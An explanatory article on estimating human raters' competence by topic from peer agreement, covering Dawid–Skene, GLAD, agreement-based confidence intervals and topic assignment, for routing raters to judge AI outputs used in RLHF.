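# Estimating rater competence by topic from peer judgements, and using it to assign human raters to AI outputs

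## What the task is and when a rater can be called competent

Companies that build large language models pay people to judge what the models write. These raters (also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers) score an output or choose the better of two, and developers use the judgements to train a model and measure how good it is. Estimating rater competence by topic means working out how often a rater is right about each subject, such as medicine or law. Many outputs have no checked answer, so the estimate has to rely on other people's labels for the same outputs, their opinions of the rater's earlier work, or the subjects they associate with the rater. Developers can then use the estimate for routing, which means choosing which rater judges which item.

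Suppose a developer shows two questions, each with two candidate answers, to a pharmacist, a tenancy lawyer and a copy editor. The first question is about the dose of a painkiller. One answer gives the right dose in two lines, and the other gives a wrong dose in several confident, well-organised paragraphs. The second question is about a landlord who is keeping a tenant's deposit, and again the longer answer reads better but gets the law wrong. The pharmacist picks the right answer about the painkiller, while the lawyer and the editor pick the wrong one. Only the lawyer picks the right answer about the deposit. On both questions, the majority picks the wrong answer and outvotes the one rater who knows the subject.

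The case is invented, but lay readers seem to make this kind of mistake. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated AI answers of low accuracy about as valid and trustworthy as answers from doctors. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), lay people who did not know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on advice from lawyers. The model wrote in more complex language, and participants may have taken complexity for quality, though the experiments did not test that explanation. The legal result is weaker evidence than the medical one because being willing to act on advice is different from judging it correct.

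### How the judgements are used, and why there is seldom an answer key

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes its standard form. Developers first train a language model on example answers that people wrote. Raters then make preference comparisons, choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. From these choices developers train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model applies what it learned from the raters' choices to answers that no person will read, so a rater's mistake can affect the scores of those answers too.

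Human judgements are also used as a standard for evaluation. HealthBench, a large test of medical answers, includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a stated criterion.

Some comparisons are easy to check. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which two answers name different men as the president of South Africa. But most outputs are new text written for a new prompt, and checking them takes an expert's time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did not expect their crowdworkers to check many facts, and noticed that the workers often preferred responses containing dead web links.

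Expert grades can't simply replace the missing answer key either, because experts often disagree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) collects the evidence on open-text legal answers, for which no answer key can list every acceptable text. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays in a 1968 study, the reliability of a single professor's grade was .58 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with .96 for the mean of all 17. On a German mock exam, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. In medicine, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Averaging many experts' grades gives a more consistent result, but as Nagl points out, consistency does not guarantee validity, since a panel can agree on a wrong grade.

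Ground truth here means the correct answer to an item, whether or not anyone knows it. A gold question is an item whose answer somebody has settled beforehand to test raters.

### Competence by topic

A rater's competence is the probability that they judge an item correctly. Competence by topic is that probability within one subject. Suppose a pharmacist is right 90% of the time on medicine and 50% on law, and a lawyer is right 50% of the time on medicine and 90% on law. If half the items are medical and half legal, both have an overall competence of 70%, so that figure can't show which of them should judge a question about painkillers.

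The split by topic also shows that a majority vote can be less accurate than a single rater. If the three raters make their errors independently, a majority of them is right on medical items 75% of the time, which is less often than the pharmacist alone.

It is unclear how finely topics should be divided. Separating medicine from law is easy to justify, but there is little evidence for dividing medicine further. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect on disagreement when physicians judged cases within their own specialty. However, they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, and they warn that the test could have missed a real effect. They also found that the identity of the physician explains only 2.4% of the variation in the labels. This figure reflects how lenient each physician is overall, so it doesn't show that all physicians are equally competent.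 Two physicians who pass the same share of responses may still pass different ones. Any differences in topic-specific skill would be part of the 81.8% of variation that neither the physician nor the criterion explains, along with plain inconsistency.

### The Boltzmann choice formula

A percentage treats all items alike, though some comparisons are harder than others. Researchers who study reward learning therefore often use a formula that takes the difference in quality into account. Write U(i) for the true quality, or utility, of answer i. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, give the probability that a rater prefers answer i to answer j as

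Pr(i ≻ j) = exp(β·U(i)) / [exp(β·U(i)) + exp(β·U(j))]

which is the same as 1 / [1 + exp(−β·(U(i) − U(j)))]. The number β, the rationality parameter, expresses how closely the rater's choices follow the true difference in quality. At β = 0 the rater guesses.

If two answers differ in quality by 1, a rater with β = 0.5 chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%. A rater with β = 2 does so with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88%. If the second rater instead gets a harder pair, whose qualities differ by only 0.25, the product of β and the difference is 0.5, as it was for the first rater, so the second rater is also right only about 62% of the time. A careful rater who receives hard items can therefore end up with the same record as a careless rater who receives easy ones.

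The same product limits what a developer can learn about β. Nobody observes U, and Freedman and colleagues prove that choices reveal β only up to an unknown scale factor, which depends on the difference in quality. Raters who judge the same pair share that factor, so the developer can still compare them. If one rater picks the better answer 88% of the time and another 62%, their log-odds are about 2 and 0.5, so the first rater's β is about four times the second's, whatever the difference in quality. In a simulation with two raters, one close to guessing, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061 after the researchers scaled the larger β to 1. The root-mean-square error is therefore about 0.25, which is small enough to tell an expert from a guesser but rather coarse for ranking two decent raters.

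A rater who guesses has a β of zero. Since β cannot be negative, the formula cannot describe a rater who does worse than guessing. This matters for the painkiller case, where polished prose can draw a rater towards the wrong answer.

Standard reward-model training uses the formula with a single β for everyone, as though one person had made every choice. Early RLHF developers did this even though they knew their raters differed. Freedman and colleagues cite three studies from 2020 to 2022 in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Those figures come from particular groups of raters judging the output of models that are now long out of date, so they shouldn't be taken as a current rate.

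The figures also measure different things. The lower end matches *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries. The upper end matches Bai and colleagues, who found about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, where chance agreement would be 50%. The third study, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports how often labelers agreed with one another, with rates of 72.6% and 77.3%. The researchers in the summary study agreed among themselves only 73% of the time, so the labelers' 23% disagreement with them cannot be read simply as labeler error.

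### Three kinds of evidence from peers

A developer without an answer key can measure how often raters agree on the same items. Several raters judge the same output, and each one's judgement serves as a peer label for the others. This takes little extra work where several people already label each item, and it gives each rater a score on every topic where the raters have enough items in common. The score directly measures only how close a rater is to the group, so the pharmacist would rank last on the painkiller question.

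Peers can also judge a rater's past work by reading earlier ratings, along with the reasons given for them, and marking how good they are. A pharmacist who is alone in a judgement but has a sound reason for it can do well under this method, provided the peers know enough to recognise that the reason is sound. Bai and colleagues did something similar, but used staff instead of peers. They identified the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of the data, and chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. They conjectured that people who write well also judge well. The 63% agreement they measured afterwards is little support for this, but without a comparison group it does not refute it either.

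Tags and endorsements describe the person, as when colleagues tag a lawyer with "tenancy law" or vouch for the lawyer in that field. This evidence is already sorted by topic and can exist before the rater has judged any items. But it doesn't include an error rate, and the people who give it may never have seen the rater judge anything.

### What the rater is there to do

All of this assumes that there is a correct answer. The philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater can have. In the extension role, raters stand in for the developers and try to answer as they would, so the developers may overrule them freely. In the evidence role, raters supply independent information about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. In the authority role, raters help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public,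 somewhat as a legislature does. Their decision gives the developers a reason to act even where no correct answer exists.

| Role of the rater | Coyne's example | Whom to choose | Does agreement between raters count as a check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Excited or neutral tone | People who reproduce the developers' judgement | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | Dose of a medicine | People with expertise in the field | Yes |
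| Evidence about community views | Offensive words in song lyrics | A representative group, or people who know its views well | No |
| Authority | Whether to take a stance on a disputed election | A random, representative group | No |

Coyne reads the summary study as extension, because its stated aim was summaries that are good according to the researchers' own judgement, and reads Bai and colleagues as evidence, because they let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The two ends of the 23–37% range therefore mean different things, since a labeler's disagreement with the researchers is an error in the first study but not necessarily in the second.

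A rater can be competent in the ordinary sense about the dose of a medicine, because a dose is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. Competence applies only partly to offensiveness. A rater can be good or bad at predicting how many people an expression would offend, but someone who reports being offended when most people are not has made no error. On tone, competence means only knowing what the developers want. Under authority, it requires little more than reading both answers, understanding the question and replying honestly.

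Many outputs contain both sorts of question. Coyne concedes that the disputed election has a factual answer, and leaves only the decision whether the model should take a stance or decline to authority. Coyne proposes dividing the annotation into separate dimensions and choosing raters for each. An older experiment, in *Safe RLHF* (2023), gives this some support. Crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of comparisons when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.

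Freedman and colleagues assume that all raters share one utility function and differ only in β and price. Where that assumption fails, a careful rater with minority values will receive a low β, as if they had made errors, and a system that routes by β will stop asking them. Freedman and colleagues warn that such estimates could correlate with education or cultural background, and that using them could exclude important perspectives.

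Experts in one field can also differ in this way. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. They agreed where the grading rules prescribed the result, but where the rules did not, one examiner followed one coherent reading and the other two followed another. Of the 26 models, 22 followed the reading of the two or came close to it. A score based on agreement would rank the lone examiner last. Three examiners provide only slight evidence, but careless grading would have produced errors everywhere, and this split appeared only where the rules left room for it. Nagl reports that under German examination law, examiners may not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong.

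Raters sometimes disagree because the item itself is flawed. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. One rough way to sort the causes is to ask whether another fact would settle the dispute, as it would for the painkiller but not for the tone.

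### The order of work

A developer who wants to route by competence can proceed in this order:

1. Gather labels, with several raters on at least some of the same items. Record the topic of each item, and whether the question has a factual answer at all.
2. Estimate each rater's competence from the evidence that peers supply.
3. Split the estimate by topic, which leaves fewer labels behind each number.
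4. Test the estimates on gold questions, before anyone relies on them. This is the step that can rescue the pharmacist.
5. Assign raters to items, weighing competence against cost and availability.
6. Check whether the new assignment produced better feedback, and whether a model trained on that feedback gives better answers.

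## Estimating competence from agreement between raters

If two pharmacists are each right on 90% of yes/no questions and make their errors independently, they agree on 82% of the questions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. Two people who guess agree on only 50%. Agreement is therefore evidence of competence even when nobody knows the answers. One pair of raters isn't enough to estimate each rater's accuracy, because an agreement rate of 74% could come from one rater at 90% and another at 80%, or from two raters at about 85%. Adding a third rater makes it possible to estimate all three accuracies.

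### Three raters without an answer key

Suppose three raters say whether each of many answers is factually correct. Rater i has competence p_i, which is the same for correct and incorrect answers, and the raters err independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their expected agreement rate is

a_ij = p_i·p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

It helps to rescale this rate so that guessing gives zero and perfect agreement gives 1. With c_ij = 2a_ij − 1, the equation becomes

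c_ij = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

Each rescaled agreement is now a product of two numbers, one for each rater. Multiplying the two products that contain rater 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other two raters:

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂·c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the items, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The rescaled values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For rater 1 the formula gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so p₁ = 0.9. The same calculation gives p₂ = 0.8 and p₃ = 0.7. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) bases its method on this equation, written in terms of error rates.

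The formula fails when raters 2 and 3 both guess, because c₂₃ is then zero. If the lawyer and the copy editor both guess on medical questions, each of the three pairs agrees half the time, as they would if the pharmacist were guessing too, so the pharmacist's skill cannot be estimated from the agreement rates.

### The mirror solution

The number 0.64 has two square roots, 0.8 and −0.8. Competences of 10%, 20% and 30% produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%, since raters who are usually wrong also agree with one another. The developer cannot tell from the labels alone which solution is correct, and so has to add an assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual choices: every rater is right at least half the time, the raters are on average, or one named rater is.

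The choice between the two solutions matters when polished prose misleads most of the raters. For example, on a batch of medical items, the pharmacist might be right 90% of the time, the lawyer 30% and the editor 20%. Even if their errors are independent, the pharmacist agrees with the lawyer on 34% of the items and with the editor on 26%, while the lawyer and the editor agree on 62%. The mirror solution fits these agreement rates equally well, but gives the pharmacist 10%, the lawyer 70% and the editor 80%. The true competences average 47% and the mirror ones 53%, so assuming that the average is above 50% leads to the mirror solution, which ranks the pharmacist last.

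If the developer requires every rater to be right at least half the time, no solution remains here, because two of the agreement rates are below 50%. The developer at least learns from this that something is wrong. The developer can select the true solution by naming the pharmacist as the trusted rater, and could justify that choice with a few gold questions.

### The Dawid–Skene model

A single percentage does not show whether a rater errs by passing nearly every answer or by rejecting good ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave the general model that most later work starts from. They developed it for medical records, where observers make errors and the patient's true response is unavailable.

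The model has two sets of unknowns, the class frequencies and the raters' confusion matrices. The class frequency π_k is the share of items whose true label is k. Rater j's confusion matrix contains the probabilities θ_j(l | k) that rater j gives label l when the true label is k. Each row adds up to 1. The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that among items with the same true label, one rater's label does not help predict another's.

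A developer who knew the true labels could calculate the confusion matrices by counting. A developer who knew the matrices and class frequencies could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each true label. Expectation–maximisation (EM) alternates between these two calculations. It commonly starts by setting q_i(k), the current probability that item i has true label k, to the share of raters who gave the item that label.

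In the maximisation step, the developer treats these probabilities as fractional counts and updates the class frequencies and matrices:

π_k = (sum of q_i(k) over all items) / (number of items)

θ_j(l | k) = (sum of q_i(k) over items to which j gave label l) / (sum of q_i(k) over all items that j labelled)

In the expectation step, the developer uses the new values to recalculate the probability of each true label, where y_ij is the label that rater j gave to item i:

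q_i(k) = π_k · ∏_j θ_j(y_ij | k) / Σ_m [π_m · ∏_j θ_j(y_ij | m)]

The product includes only the raters who labelled the item, so missing labels are not a problem. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" route to the estimates. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) explains that each round raises the probability of the observed labels under the model, but that the process may stop at a local maximum. The paper suggests running EM several times from different starting points. Starting from the majority vote also tends to resolve the mirror problem in the majority's favour, which is wrong for a batch where most raters are misled by polished prose.

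### One round on a small table

In this invented example, five raters say whether each of eight answers is factually correct.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | Share of yes votes | Probability of yes after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no | no | 0.40 | 0.62 |
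| 5 | no | no | no | no | yes | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 6 | no | no | no | yes | no | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no | no | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 8 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Each rater agrees with the majority on six of the eight items, so scoring by majority agreement gives all five 75%, but EM gives them different estimates. The starting probabilities of yes add up to 4 across the eight items, so the class frequency of yes is 0.5. Rater A said yes to items 1 to 4, whose probabilities add up to 2.8, so θ_A(yes | yes) is 2.8/4 = 0.70. Rater C said yes to items 1, 2, 7 and 8, which gives 2.4/4 = 0.60. The table is symmetrical, so these figures also hold for items whose true label is no. B has the same figures as A, and D and E have the same figures as C.

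On item 4, A and B said yes and the other three raters said no. The expectation step gives 0.5 × 0.7² × 0.4³ = 0.0157 for a true label of yes and 0.5 × 0.3² × 0.6³ = 0.0097 for no. After one round, the probability of yes is therefore 0.0157/(0.0157 + 0.0097), or about 62%, even though most raters said no.

The second round puts A and B at 82% and the others at 57%, and the third gives 95% and 52%. If the developer keeps running EM, A and B approach 100% and the others 50%. Eight items are too few to support an estimate of 100%. The result also depends entirely on A and B giving the same label every time, which could happen because both are experts or because one copies the other.

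A full confusion matrix needs a lot of data because, for L possible labels, it has L(L − 1) free numbers per rater, or 20 on a five-point scale. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets. A simpler version has a separate accuracy for each true label, or five numbers per rater on that scale. The simplest has one accuracy per rater. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses one number per model to estimate the reliability of language models from their answers alone, assuming that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the remaining candidates. For preference comparisons, one number per rater is a reasonable start if the developer shuffles the order of the two answers, though it won't show whether a rater tends to choose whichever answer comes first.

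### Comparison with a majority vote

A majority vote counts every rater equally, whereas the Dawid–Skene model weights each rater's vote according to their confusion matrix. Raykar and colleagues show that, for yes/no labels, this weight is the log-odds of the rater being right on yes items plus the log-odds of being right on no items. A rater who is right 90% of the time on both has a weight of about 4.4, and a rater at 60% has about 0.8, so one label from the first outweighs five from raters like the second. With the three raters at 90%, 80% and 70%, if the best rater says yes and the other two say no, the probability of yes is 49%, assuming both answers are equally common.

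*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the model overrules the majority. Two raters choose category 1, and a third, more accurate rater chooses category 2. The model gives category 1 a probability of only 11%, partly because only 20% of the items belong to that category. If the categories were equally common, the same three labels would give category 1 a probability of about 34%, so the model would still favor category 2.

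The model also handles bad raters better than a vote does. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a rater who chooses category 1 on 90% of the items regardless of the true answer. This rater's labels are equally probable under either true answer, so they don't affect the model's estimate of which is correct. A rater who always gives the wrong answer is as informative as one who is always right, once the model has estimated that rater's error pattern. But if too many raters are usually wrong, the model cannot determine which answers are correct. Passonneau and Carpenter found no raters of this kind in their datasets.

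Dawid–Skene's advantage over a majority vote depends on how much the raters differ in accuracy. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 1,500 yes/no items and 12 raters. Five raters had accuracies of 85% to 97%, five had 58% to 72%, and two had 35% to 50%. With three, five or seven labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote did. Without the two worst raters, the gain fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. The simulated raters erred independently, as the model assumes, so the gain may well be smaller with real raters.

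Real data with known answers are rarer. Raykar and colleagues had four radiologists' ratings of 75 breast lesions, along with biopsy results. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Their version of the model reached 0.944 and majority voting reached 0.937, a negligible difference in a set this small. In a simulation with one expert and seven novices, the model reached 0.967 and majority voting 0.872.

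Passonneau and Carpenter ran a much larger study, in which 228 crowdworkers chose the meanings of 45 English words in about 1,000 sentences per word, with up to 25 labels per sentence. For 42 of the words, the model gave at least 80% of the sentences a label with a probability above 99%. This measures the model's confidence, not its accuracy. Trained annotators' labels matched the crowd's most common choice more often than they matched the model's labels. Passonneau and Carpenter argue that the model's labels are better, but they had no independent answer key to test this.

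### Learning from the items as well as the labels

Plain Dawid–Skene starts every item with the same class frequency π. Raykar and colleagues replace π with a classifier's prediction for each item, which in the breast study was based on eight features of the lesion's shape. The expectation step combines that prediction with the radiologists' labels, and the maximisation step retrains the classifier on the resulting probabilities. In a simulation based on 2,115 mammogram findings, with five simulated radiologists, learning the labels and the classifier together recovered the labels with an area of 0.972. Estimating the labels first and training the classifier afterwards gave 0.921.

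For AI outputs, the classifier could use the text of the answer. This would help most where each item has few labels. But if raters share a taste for long answers, the classifier can learn that length predicts a good label, and the model will then assign higher competence to raters who prefer long answers.

Their second addition is a prior on each rater's accuracy, which works like a record of imaginary earlier labels. Suppose the prior is worth seven right labels out of ten. A rater who then gets three out of three right has an estimate of 10/13, or 77%, instead of 100%. Such a prior would have kept raters A and B below 100% in the small table.

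Both models still assume that a rater is equally accurate on all items with the same true label. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that this is not entirely true, since some radiologists are better at finding certain kinds of lesion, and models that split competence by topic address that. Difficulty is a separate problem. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, add it in a model called GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties). Rater i labels item j correctly with probability

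1 / [1 + exp(−α_i·e_j)]

where α_i is the rater's ability and e_j is the ease of the item, always positive. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with ability in place of β and ease in place of the difference in quality. Unlike β, ability can be negative, so GLAD can describe a rater who does worse than guessing. As with β, the labels fix ability only up to a scale factor, so the absolute numbers depend on the priors that Whitehill and colleagues put on ability and ease.

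EM estimates the abilities, the ease of each item and the true labels together. Ability and ease have no simple counting formula, so EM searches for their best values by gradient ascent. In a simulation of 2,000 images and 20 labelers, Whitehill and colleagues found that the starting point hardly mattered.

In another simulation, half of the 1,000 images were easy enough for everyone to label correctly. On the hard half, good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabeled 4.5% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and a majority vote 11.2%. The bad labelers average 77% over all the images, so a model that ignores difficulty gives their labels too much weight on the hard ones. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, but a majority vote would then almost never be wrong, so the ratio was presumably the reverse.

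In a test on real data, 20 crowdworkers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed enjoyment. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78.12% of the photographs, while majority vote matched the experts on 71.88%, a difference of ten photographs. Labelling every smile as merely social would have matched the experts on 64%.

In GLAD, the harder an item is, the closer able raters come to guessing. The model cannot represent an item that draws able raters towards a particular wrong answer. Jeong and Chung (2023), in *Recovering Top-Two Answers and Confusion Probability in Multi-Choice Crowdsourcing*, assume that each multiple-choice item has a second plausible answer, and measure a rater's reliability by how often the rater picks either of the top two. They point out that the one-number Dawid–Skene model counts confusion between these two answers as the rater's error.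 They still assume that raters are more likely to pick the true answer than the other one, so their model would not help in the pharmacist's case either.

### What the labels must contain

For yes/no items, the full model needs three raters because two give fewer independent frequencies than the model has unknowns. The unknowns are one class frequency and two accuracies per rater. Two raters can produce four patterns of labels, which give three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Three raters can produce eight patterns, which give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three or more informative raters suffice under conditional independence, once an assumption has ruled out the mirror solution. A rater is informative if their labels depend on the truth, so someone who guesses or always says yes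 doesn't count towards the three.

The raters must also share items. The method of Joglekar and colleagues requires each pair of raters in a group of three to have at least one item in common, and in practice many more. If one group of raters sees only medical outputs and another sees only legal ones, the groups share no items, so the developer cannot compare raters across them without a further assumption.

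To choose between the mirror solutions, the developer needs raters who are right more often than not, at least on average, or another method, such as gold questions. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for models that process sound and video, fixed the labels of a gold subset in advance and used each annotator's errors on that subset to set their starting confusion matrix. Whitehill and colleagues also suggest fixing known labels. Even with three informative raters and a way to choose between the mirror solutions, a particular EM run may not find the best estimates.

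Conditional independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose shared errors raise the agreement between raters 2 and 3 from 62% to 70%, while rater 1 stays independent. The three-rater formula then estimates rater 1's competence at 81% instead of 90% and rater 2's at 89% instead of 80%, so rater 2 ranks above rater 1. Some items are easier than others, which causes some dependence even when raters have no contact. Raykar and colleagues note that almost all radiologists give the same label to an advanced cancer because it is easy to see.

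Finally, the items must have correct answers. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to DICES, a pair of datasets in which many people rated safety. The model treated legitimate minority disagreement as incompetence and concentrated its probability on the label "unsafe". This happened in both the sparse and the dense dataset, so a shortage of labels probably does not explain it.

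### Confidence intervals without gold questions

EM gives each rater an estimate without saying how far it might be off. Joglekar and colleagues obtain an interval from the agreement rates:

1. Calculate the agreement rate of each pair. Over n shared items, its variance is a_ij(1 − a_ij)/n.
2. Calculate how the rates vary together. Two rates that share rater j have a covariance of p_j(1 − p_j)(2a_ik − 1)/n, where i and k are the other two raters.
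3. Find how far the competence estimate moves when each agreement rate changes slightly, using the derivatives of the three-rater formula.
4. Combine the three sets of numbers into a standard error, and add and subtract 1.96 standard errors for a 95% interval.

For the raters at 90%, 80% and 70%, with 100 shared items, these formulas give rater 1 a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval is 90% plus or minus 15 points, which extends above 100%, so the approximation is not fully reliable here. If rater 1 had answered 100 gold questions instead, the interval would be plus or minus 6 points. In this example, 100 items shared by three raters measure rater 1's accuracy about as precisely as 14 or 15 gold questions would.

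The earlier *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) required every rater to label every item. Joglekar and colleagues remove that restriction by calculating each pair's agreement rate only over the items that both raters labelled. If, out of 100 items, rater 1 labels the first 80, rater 2 the last 80 and rater 3 the middle 80, then raters 1 and 2 share 60 items, each of the other pairs shares 70, and all three raters share 60. The variance of each pair's agreement rate depends on the number of items that pair shares. The covariance between two rates also depends on how many items all three raters share, since rates calculated from nearly separate sets of items hardly vary together.

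To assess one rater among more than three, the method divides the other raters into pairs and adds that rater to each pair. Each group of three yields an estimate, and the method averages these estimates using weights that minimize the variance of the average. In a simulation with seven raters and uneven overlap, the weights cut the width of the 50% interval from about 0.12 to about 0.05. The width was roughly inversely proportional to the share of items that each rater labelled, so sparse labelling produced much wider intervals.

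Joglekar and colleagues tested the intervals on three real datasets with known answers, including one with 164 workers and 800 sentence pairs. The intervals contained the workers' measured error rates about as often as they should, except at high confidence levels, where they were too narrow. This happened because agreement between some workers was close to 50%, where the formula nearly divides by zero. Removing workers who disagreed with the majority on more than 40% of their items improved the result. On a batch of polished wrong answers, that step would remove the pharmacist for disagreeing with the majority, before the calculation began.

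The confidence interval matters most when a developer is about to dismiss a rater. Joglekar and colleagues compare a worker who got one item wrong out of three with another who got ten wrong out of thirty. Both have an estimated error rate of one third, but even when the correct answers are known, the 95% Wilson interval is 6% to 79% for the first worker and 19% to 51% for the second. A good worker with a true error rate of 10% has a 27% chance of making at least one error in three items, but only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of making ten or more in thirty. A developer who dismisses raters on records as short as the first worker's will lose good ones and, as Joglekar and colleagues add, get a reputation that makes it harder to recruit.

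## Splitting the estimate by topic

The models in the previous section give each rater one accuracy, or one for each true label, regardless of topic, so a specialist's score depends on the mix of items. The pharmacist who is 90% accurate on medicine and 50% on law scores 70% on an even mix of the two, but would score only 54% if one item in ten were medical. Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, warn that a model with one score per rater would treat an expert in a single domain as unreliable, even on items in that domain.

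The wrong score also distorts the inferred answers. Suppose the pharmacist says that a medical answer is correct, while a lawyer with the opposite strengths and a copy editor who is right 60% of the time on both subjects say it is incorrect. If correct and incorrect answers are equally common, the pharmacist has a 40% chance of being right based on the overall scores of 70%, 70% and 60%. Based on the scores for medicine of 90%, 50% and 60%, the chance is 86%.

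Splitting the score helps with routing only if different raters are best in different topics. If everyone does ten points worse on law than on medicine, the same rater is still the best choice for both. Zheng, Li and Cheng, in *DOCS*, measured crowdworkers' accuracy on 360 questions about basketball, food, cars and countries. At least 15 workers got 90% or more of the car questions right, while scores on food were relatively low, but the food questions could have been harder. One of the three busiest workers did well in two domains and badly in the others, which is a better sign of specialisation, though it comes from only one person.

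### Giving each item a topic

In a preference comparison, both answers respond to the same prompt, so it makes sense to take the topic from the prompt. If the developer also used the answers, the style of the answers could affect which topic is assigned to an item.

The simplest method is to have a person or a classifier file each prompt under a fixed list of headings, such as medicine and law. The headings are easy to understand, which makes errors easier to spot. Filing errors make specialists look more alike than they are. If a fifth of the items under medicine are really about law, the pharmacist's expected score there falls from 90% to 82% and the lawyer's rises from 50% to 58%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24.

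Some items belong to two topics. Zheng and colleagues mention a question about who owns the Italian football club Atalanta, which concerns both business and sport. Their system, DOCS (Domain-Aware Crowdsourcing System), therefore gives each item a domain vector, a list of topic shares that add up to 1. It calculates the shares using a knowledge base, a structured collection of facts about people, places and things.

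The paper's example is the question "Does Michael Jordan win more NBA championships than Kobe Bryant?", with politics, sports and films as the possible domains. A program first finds the names in the question and lists what each could refer to. "Michael Jordan" is the basketball player with probability 0.7, a computer scientist with probability 0.2 and an actor with probability 0.1. "NBA" is the basketball league with probability 0.8 and the National Bar Association with probability 0.2. "Kobe Bryant" has only one meaning.

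The knowledge base lists the domains of each meaning. Jordan the player counts once under sports and once under films, because he starred in a film. The actor counts only under films, and the league and Bryant only under sports. The computer scientist and the bar association belong to none of the three domains. For each combination of meanings, DOCS adds up the counts and works out what share of them is sports:

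| "Michael Jordan" | "NBA" | Probability | Sports count / total count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | League | 0.56 | 3/4 |
| Player | Bar association | 0.14 | 2/3 |
| Computer scientist | League | 0.16 | 2/2 |
| Computer scientist | Bar association | 0.04 | 1/1 |
| Actor | League | 0.08 | 2/3 |
| Actor | Bar association | 0.02 | 1/2 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is 0.78. The domain vector is therefore 0 for politics, 0.78 for sports and 0.22 for films.

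DOCS considers up to 20 meanings for each name, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of names. Many combinations lead to the same counts, so DOCS goes through the names one at a time and keeps only the possible counts and their probabilities. This took less than a minute for each of four test sets, whereas listing every combination took more than a day.

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts, treats each group as a topic, and describes a text as a mixture of topics. It needs no knowledge base. Zheng and colleagues compared DOCS with two topic models, each set to find four topics. On the 360 questions, which had very similar wording within each domain, all three methods found the right domain almost every time. On another 400 questions with more varied wording, DOCS found the right domain for over 95%. The topic models grouped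 questions about the heights of basketball players with questions about the heights of mountains. One-line questions contain few words for a topic model to use, so it may do better on long prompts.

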